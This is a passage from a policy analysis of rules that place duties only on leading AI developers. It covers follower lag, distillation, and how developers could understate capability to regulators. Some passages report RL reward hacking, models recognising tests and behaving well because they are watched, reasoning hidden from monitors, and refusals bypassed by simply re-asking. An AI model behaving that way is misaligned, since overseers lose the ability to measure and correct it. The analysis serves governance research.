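A time window of w months covers the follower if its lag ℓ ≤ w, whatever the pace of progress. If the leader sped up to two points a month, the follower with the four-month lag would be eight points behind, outside the six-point margin but still within a six-month window. A distance rule therefore stops covering some followers when the field is moving fastest, which a regulator is unlikely to want. Under a ranking rule, the lag matters only because it affects how many rivals are ahead of the follower.

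Developers release models at intervals, so the date of the test matters too. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, each as good as the leader's best from four months earlier. On release day the follower is four points behind and covered. After two months it is more than six points behind and becomes exempt until its next release. The duties therefore apply for two months in every six if the regulator keeps repeating the test, but all the time if it settles each model's status on release day.

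### What each way of catching up saves

In distillation, the follower sends many prompts to the leader's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The leader needed experiments and expert labour to work out how to get good answers to hard programming tasks. The follower gets those answers for the price of the queries, though it still needs a base model good enough to learn from them. It can also start quickly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, says the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

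A follower can copy a leading model's capabilities without copying its safeguards. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House warned in April that this kind of copying can strip away a model's guardrails. The White House was referring to political neutrality, but a follower could also leave out the leader's training to refuse help with cyberattacks.

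Followers that use published methods avoid paying for the experiments that failed. Some have also found cheaper methods of their own. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese companies with a tenfold cut in the calculations behind "attention", the mechanism that lets a language model relate each piece of text to all the others.

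Epoch AI's model database puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 86 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index, at 148.2 against 147.4. Kumar and Manning's frontier-connected threshold, with its tenfold margin, would not come close to covering Kimi K2.5. A distance rule measured in compute can exempt a follower that is only a few months behind in capability.

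A developer can skip most of the training by adapting an open-weight model that someone else has finished. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If the underlying model is below the regulatory threshold, the product is exempt too, unless the developer's additions push it over. The White House's voluntary reviews may already have a similar gap. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the reviews had so far covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones.

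A follower that steals a leading model's weights avoids the work and expense of developing the model and has no lag behind the leader, whereas stealing research secrets only shortens the lag. The stolen copy would score as high as the original, so any rule triggered by capability relative to the leading models would formally cover it, but the thief would be unlikely to comply with duties such as filing safety reports.

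Legal copying lets a follower gain capability without taking on duties, but only up to a point. A follower that shortens its lag from eight months to just over six gains almost two points of capability and stays exempt. If it shortens the lag any further, it has to comply, so it faces the same choice as a developer deciding whether to hold back.

### How far behind the followers are

Among the followers, researchers have most closely measured open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

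Epoch AI estimates that the best open model lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

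The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. So the same followers can look four, six or eight months behind, depending on how one reads the index. On average, a six-month window with the lenient test would cover them, but a six-point margin on the same index would not.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why it may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks in April and found a longer lag of about eight months behind the frontier.

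Several groups have measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

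The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study in which Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks AI models could complete by how long those tasks take a human expert. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of tasks closed models could complete had been doubling in about the same time, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long.

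The most recent figure comes from an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dated 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber capabilities, and it scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag in months | Inside a six-month window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | general | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | yes |
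| CAISI, April 2026 | general | about 8 | no |
| AISI, mid-2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 | depends on the test |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | cyber | 5.7 | barely |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 | at the edge or outside |

All of these lags fall within twelve months, so the one-year definitions that the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues use would cover the leading open models, at least where the law could reach their developers. A six-month window would leave the models' status in doubt, because different methods give lag estimates that differ from each other by as much as they differ from six months.

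The groups disagree partly because they measure the lag differently. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag on the day a follower's model comes out. Epoch AI's average for general capability also counts the days between releases, as the follower's latest model gets older. The follower described earlier, which releases every six months, would be four months behind by AISI's method and seven months behind by a day-by-day average.

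American followers can be much closer to the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, less than three points below the best model then available, so a rule that covered models within six points of the best would have applied to it.

The estimates diverged further in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who said China had caught up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched just a week before. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, accepts that the scores suggest China has caught up but argues for looking more closely at what the benchmarks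 measure. CAISI's results support that caution. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

By December the gap between American and Chinese models looked wide again. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, which asks why American models have pulled ahead, the industry commentator 祁 (2026) notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index, with a score of 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index, before Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished tests in late October. If a law covered the top ten models on that index, the revision alone would have exempted Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lag might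 grow to nine months.

A single benchmark can mislead even more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Epoch AI's cyber index puts the same model more than half a year behind.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the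 agencies also listed which American models each firm had used and how it disguised its requests.

According to Osmonbekov, the agencies also alleged that the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. In their view, this let DeepSeek understate its model's training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's own research.

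The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic. In February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. It made a second disclosure in June. SCSP's totals attribute at least 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Alibaba's took place between 22 April and 5 June, at about 640,000 a day. SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently checked them.

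The counts measure how much the companies asked, not how much their models learned from the answers. Alibaba and MiniMax had the highest counts, but the Chinese models that stood out in the summer of 2026 came from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Z.ai isn't in Anthropic's totals. This is only weak evidence against the agencies' view, because the totals exclude copying from other American companies and any that Anthropic missed. A few well-chosen exchanges might also be more useful than millions of routine ones.

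Other observers give more credit to engineering. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation of that model is that Z.ai, which has worked on the same line of models since 2021, is very good at its job. Companies with little compute also have a strong reason to economise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

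SCSP accepts that some Chinese gains come from genuine engineering, but says benchmark data can't separate these from gains due to distillation. A better test would be what happens when the leaders cut off access. According to 祁, American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own models, compute and data. The wider gap in late 2026 is consistent with distillation having played a large role, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it came just after Artificial Analysis changed its tests and while export controls were limiting Chinese access to chips.

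### What happens when duties slow only the leaders

Critics of rules that apply only to leading developers often worry that rivals will catch up while the leaders comply. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lag matters less than the gap there would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from domestic compute, talent and data from those that come from the United States. The latter arrive through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants.

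The split between a follower's own work and its copying matters when rules slow the leader. Suppose strict duties cut the leader's pace to half a point a month, and three followers outside the law's reach each start eight months behind. The first relies entirely on its own work and still gains a point a month. The second only copies, so it is always where the leader was eight months earlier. The third gets half its progress from its own work and half from copying.

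| Months after the slowdown | Leader | Follower, all its own work | Follower, half copied | Follower, all copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 8 | 104 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 108 | 108 | 106 | 104 |
| 24 | 112 | 116 | 112 | 108 |

For the first eight months, all three followers look the same, because the pure copier is still copying what the leader did before the slowdown. An observer who saw the gap shrink from eight points to four might conclude that the follower was about to take the lead. The independent follower catches up in month 16 and the half-copier in month 24, but the pure copier stays four points behind indefinitely.

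A follower subject to the law would take on the same duties as the leader in month four, when the gap falls to six points. If those duties slow it as much as they slow the leader, it gets no closer. A relative trigger therefore lets domestic followers catch up as far as the margin without taking on duties, but only developers outside the jurisdiction might go on to overtake the leader.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on the part of this argument about copying. They propose ways for the US government to slow frontier development at home, and expect this to slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill, and weaker models and algorithms to steal. They seem right that China would slow, but how much depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

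One of their own options shows how a rule that covers only some developers could backfire by giving a follower slightly better research tools than the leader. Under this option, companies could automate AI research only with a model that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the running example, the leader's researchers would have to use a model that scores 91, while a foreign follower eight months behind could use its newest model, which scores 92.

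Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a research lead of a few months matters less than compute, and that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the leader could slow to a little over half speed before an independent Chinese rival matched its pace. The "all its own work" column above would then be much too favorable to the follower.

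If Chinese companies do research at around half the American speed, as the same estimate suggests, their lag should be growing steadily, yet most measurements put it between four and eight months. Progress copied from American companies could explain the discrepancy, as could efficiency gains that a comparison of compute leaves out. Parrack concedes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if rivals can distill the models or steal the weights, so the compute argument works only if American companies can protect their models from both.

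Compliance might also slow the leaders less than the table assumes. Parrack points to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace could avoid some of those setbacks. Disclosure duties probably slow research very little.

A licence that takes three months delays the leader's releases but need not slow the research behind them. An independent follower eight months behind would then be only five months behind the leader's latest public model. A follower that distills public models would stay eight months behind, because it would also get those models three months later. A similar delay has occurred without a licence. In August, Axios described some American companies slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed ahead and tuned their open models for cyber tasks.

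### How much time the lag gives defenders

The best argument for exempting followers is that their capabilities are no longer new. The leader reached the same level months earlier, while subject to the full duties, and everyone else has had time to prepare. AISI uses this idea when it calls the lag a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

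Whether the time is long enough depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose defenders start work s months after the leader's release and need D months to finish. If the follower arrives after ℓ months, they are exposed for

s + D − ℓ months

or not at all if the result is zero or less. If they start one month after the release and need three months to fix a software flaw, they finish four months before a follower with an eight-month lag arrives. A follower with a four-month lag arrives on the day they finish. If they need two years to replace old hospital equipment, they remain exposed for 17 months even with the longer lag.

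So a few months can be enough if defenders can use the leader's model to find the problem and fix it with an update that users install quickly. Even then, the update can help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, though half a year behind by the usual measures, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the new version, at about $1,000 each for six releases. In August, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

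Defenders also haven't faced quite the same threat before, because the closed model came with monitoring, account bans and refusals. An open model's developer can't enforce these once people have downloaded the weights. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times, and CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive cyber tasks.

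The follower's version can also be far cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek 28 cents. At those prices, an attacker could run about 45 times as many attacks for the same money, and an organisation that coped with a few may not cope with that many.

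Open models help defenders too, particularly those without access to the leader's best system. The Next Web reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

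The argument for exempting followers therefore supports a margin at least as long as the slowest important defence takes to prepare. A regulator that chooses six months may be implicitly assuming that society can adapt to any new capability in that time. This is plausible for some software flaws but much less so for biological weapons, where defences may need new drugs or vaccines. The regulator is also assuming that the lag will stay steady, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. If a follower repeated those jumps within two months, defenders would have only two months to prepare.

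### When a follower's release weakens the leader's safeguards

A follower without duties can also affect how careful the leader is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it may adjust those requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

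OpenAI attached four conditions to such an adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In a 2026 document on its legal obligations, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

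The clause depends on what the rival's system can do and how well the rival protects it, so a follower below the line could trigger it if OpenAI regarded that follower as a frontier developer. In the running example, the follower releases a model at 110 in month 18 without any required safeguards. The leader could then argue that its own restrictions on tasks at that level achieve little, because anyone who wants help can get it elsewhere.

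That argument has some force, but it applies to fewer cases than it might appear to. The leader's model is at 118 by then, so the follower's release doesn't justify relaxing safeguards on tasks that only the stronger model can do. Even at 110, the leader may have far more users, and its monitoring still catches those who never try another product. The condition about overall risk should rule out a general loosening of safeguards, though OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

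The type of duty determines how much of this the law would prevent. If a statute prescribes particular tests or safeguards, the leader must keep them whatever a follower releases. Under the American state laws, a developer could probably lower its safeguards and still follow its published safety framework if that framework already lets it respond to rivals.

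## How a developer can look further behind than it is

A developer that holds back gives up capability, and one that copies the leader has to wait for the leader to move first. A developer that only appears to be behind avoids both problems. It keeps the better model, while the regulator relies on a score or compute figure that is too low.

Suppose a developer understates its position, and each year there is a chance p that the regulator finds out and fines it F dollars. If the duties would cost K a year, then on money alone understating pays when

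p × F < K

This condition doesn't depend on v, the value of a point of capability. Suppose a developer is two points above the line and earns $100 million a year from each point. Holding back would save it $50 million but lose it $200 million. Understating its capability would save the same $50 million, and with a one-in-ten chance of a $150 million fine, the expected cost would be only $15 million. Strong developers may therefore have a reason to understate their products' capability even though they have little reason to weaken them.

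A developer can also finish a model and keep it for its own staff. It loses the sales but still gets help with research and software. If internal use preserves a share u of the value of the extra g points, keeping the model private costs (1 − u) × v × g. With u at 80 per cent, the same developer loses $40 million and saves $50 million. If the law counts only released models, the developer can do this without making a false statement.

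### What a developer can understate

A model's training compute depends on which operations are counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found several gaps in the European AI Act and the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked. The order left it unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would exceed the threshold only if both stages were counted. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

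If a developer uses an earlier model that was below the threshold to train a new one, neither the order nor the Act makes clear how to count the earlier model's training compute. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on answers. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The developer pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model, so this approach suits a small number of valuable research tasks better than a cheap mass-market product.

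Doing extra work on answers also makes compute harder to monitor from outside. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that very large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Extra work on answers could look much like ordinary customer traffic. Outsiders already misjudge training compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, well below outside estimates.

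A company has less room to understate its test scores, because it wants customers and investors to see high ones and can't easily advertise one score and report a lower one to the regulator. It can still choose some of the test settings, such as which tools the model may use and how long it may work. If a model is only used internally, the regulator has no advertised score to check against.

Whether and when a developer releases a model can matter as much as the model's score. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a developer that offers its best model only to a few selected customers could argue that the 12 months of wide deployment have not begun.

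Where a law has a revenue test, whether a developer is covered may depend on which company in its group owns the model. Suppose the duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a group earns $2 billion through a sales company but trains its models in a research affiliate that earns almost nothing. If the law doesn't add up revenue across the group, it covers neither company, because the affiliate earns too little and the sales company doesn't own the model. A rule that covers the three top-ranked developers needs to count a group as one developer. Otherwise two affiliates of the same group could take two of the three places and push an independent developer off the list.

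### When the leader's best model is unreleased

Under a fixed floor, a missing or false figure affects only the developer that should have supplied it, but under a distance rule, a missing or false figure from the leader also affects everyone else, because the leader's figure sets the line for them.

Suppose the leader has an internal model that scores 110, but its best public model scores 105. Its three followers score 103, 101 and 98, and the margin is six points.

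| Models the regulator counts | Line | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| All models, including internal ones | 104 | the leader |
| Released models only | 99 | the leader and the followers at 103 and 101 |

Two followers now have duties that cost them $50 million each, though they are seven and nine points behind the real frontier. The leader is covered either way, so it saves nothing on company-wide duties, but it saves on per-model duties because the regulator doesn't count its model that scores 110. The extra testing may make the followers' models safer, but the most capable model doesn't get that testing.

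A close rival limits how far the line can fall. By the time the leader reached 110, the nearest of the four original followers would be at 107. If the leader showed only 105, the rival at 107 would become the reference model and the line would fall to 101. Only the follower at 103 would become covered as a result. The leader can move the line a long way only if it is well ahead of everyone else, which is also when outsiders would find it hardest to guess how capable its best model is.

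Accounting choices have the same effect when the measure is compute. Kumar and Manning's frontier-connected threshold is one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If the leader used 5 × 10^26 operations but reports only the 3 × 10^26 from the first stage, the threshold falls from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. A follower that used 4 × 10^25 is then covered, even if the leader honestly believed the later stage didn't count.

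Gaps of this size exist between real models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the best released Claude model, Fable 5.2, a score of 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. An internal model from November scores 186.3, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. A rule that covered models within six points of the leader would set its threshold at 173.4 if it counted only released models, which would cover GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 180.3 if it also counted the internal model, which would exempt it.

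The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones. OpenAI also has an unreleased model whose score on this index Anthropic doesn't know. No law uses a rule that applies only to the leading models, and Anthropic published the figures itself, so this isn't a case of a company hiding a model to shift a rule's threshold.

A general index can also unintentionally understate an internal model's capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, discusses "Model 2", which Anthropic reserved for internal use in the summer of 2026. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, roughly a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 per cent against Mythos 5's 50.3 on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given it the usual range of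 general skills because it didn't need them. A company that builds a model only to speed up its own research could have an unremarkable index score and still be moving further ahead of its rivals.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure frontier models in order to limit them. Neither proposed a relative trigger, but such a trigger would need a measure that works across companies and that the companies can't easily distort.

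The measure was pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely options. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

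OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare perplexity with one another and use it in shared safety standards. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), described a system in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

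Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and objected to using loss as the limit, mainly because loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

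| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss can show the least a model can probably do, but not the most. A high loss therefore doesn't show that a model is weak, which is a serious defect if the regulator is worried about developers that want to look weak.

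Kaplan also argues that a developer could let its measured loss get worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy models for their loss. To lower a capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that auditors would catch the lie more easily. This argument seems right for products on sale but is weaker for internal models, which customers don't see.

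Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they could also find better ways to train while they wait. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. A flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score and neglect the task, and more intense training makes this worse.

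As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it was being evaluated. Kaplan also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

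The table is nearly decisive evidence against a limit based on loss alone. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's actual proposal, which included other measurements. The claim about safety rests on four models from one company and could turn out to be true or false.

A relative trigger would also have a problem if it compared models by loss. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, while Anthropic uses different data and units. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 and Fable 5.2's is 0.237, but these numbers don't show which model is ahead or by how much.

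### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic, a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

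Even with internal data, METR could not determine very precisely how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks was probably about twice Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

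The public could see much less of the evidence than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Almost no important evidence was redacted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That pilot covered the risk of AI agents operating without permission, a subject less likely to expose research secrets.

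Wording can matter a great deal near a threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

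The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a company that reports only whether it has crossed a threshold can be accurate and still conceal how close it is.

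### Ways to make understatement harder

Common accounting rules would keep developers from understating their compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. If a model learned from an earlier one, they would have regulators multiply its training compute by up to ten to account for the savings, so a training run of 2 × 10^25 could count as 2 × 10^26. They would also take account of the compute a model uses to answer queries. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and a single multiplier would overstate the compute of some models and understate that of others. Even so, under a relative trigger, a crude rule that everyone follows may work better than a refined one that each company interprets for itself, because the trigger depends on how models compare.

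No accounting rule helps if the regulator doesn't know a model exists. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include evaluators with "employee-like access", a proposal Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A legal requirement would matter most for a company with something to hide, since it could otherwise choose not to host evaluators.

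Such access takes a lot of work. METR's visit took about 27 person-weeks, so one round covering five developers would take well over two and a half person-years. A regulator that only had to place each model on an index could work faster, but would have to repeat the exercise as the models changed.

Counting internal models also creates a secrecy problem. If the margin is six points and the regulator publishes a line of 104, every rival can work out that someone has a model that scores 110. The regulator could keep the line confidential and tell each developer only whether it is covered. Developers would then reveal less to one another, but a follower planning its next model would not know what score would make the rules apply to it.

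Private tests are better at preventing exaggerated scores than understated ones. A developer that hasn't seen the questions can't prepare its model for them, but it could still submit a weaker version or choose poor settings. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the model they receive is the one its own researchers use, and run it with the same tools. Kaplan's preferred combination of measures would also help, because a developer would have to make all of them look consistently low while its staff kept using the stronger model. The combination includes a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

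The effect of a penalty depends on the chance of detection. If a regulator has a one-in-twenty chance of catching a company that understates its position to save $50 million, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is 20 per cent of revenue, far above the European maximum of 3 per cent. Better access would therefore do more than a somewhat higher fine. A fine based only on what the leader saved would also ignore the harm to others. In the example with the hidden model at 110, two followers together paid $100 million a year for duties that the correct line would not have imposed.

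## How leaders shift the line or the standard that rivals face

Under a relative trigger, a leader that releases a better model raises the line, which frees rivals that fall below it from duties, whether or not the leader intends this. The leader may also be able to change what the duties require, and it can lobby lawmakers to rewrite them. Raising the standard makes the duties heavier for everyone they still cover.

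### When a better model frees a rival

Suppose the leader scores 110, which puts the line at 104, and a rival at 105 has to comply. The leader then releases a model that scores 114. The line rises to 108, and the rival becomes exempt without doing anything. If complying cost the rival $50 million a year, it saves that amount.

This gives the leader only a weak reason to hold back. At $20 million a point, a four-point jump earns the leader $80 million a year, so it would gain even if its profit fell by every dollar the rival saved. In practice its profit would fall by much less. Audits and reports cost about the same however many customers a company has, so a rival that no longer pays for them has little reason to cut its prices, though it may spend the money on research. A licence would make the leader's loss larger, because an exempt rival could start selling its next model three months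 sooner.

The rival becomes exempt as soon as the leader passes 111. Suppose the leader's best model would score h points more than that, and the leader loses L dollars a year once the rival is exempt. Stopping at 111 pays when

v × h < L

If L is $10 million and a point is worth $20 million, only a leader within half a point of 111 would stop there. If a point is worth $100 million, the leader would have to be within a tenth of a point. A relative line may therefore delay an occasional small upgrade, but the leader has little reason to give up a large advance.

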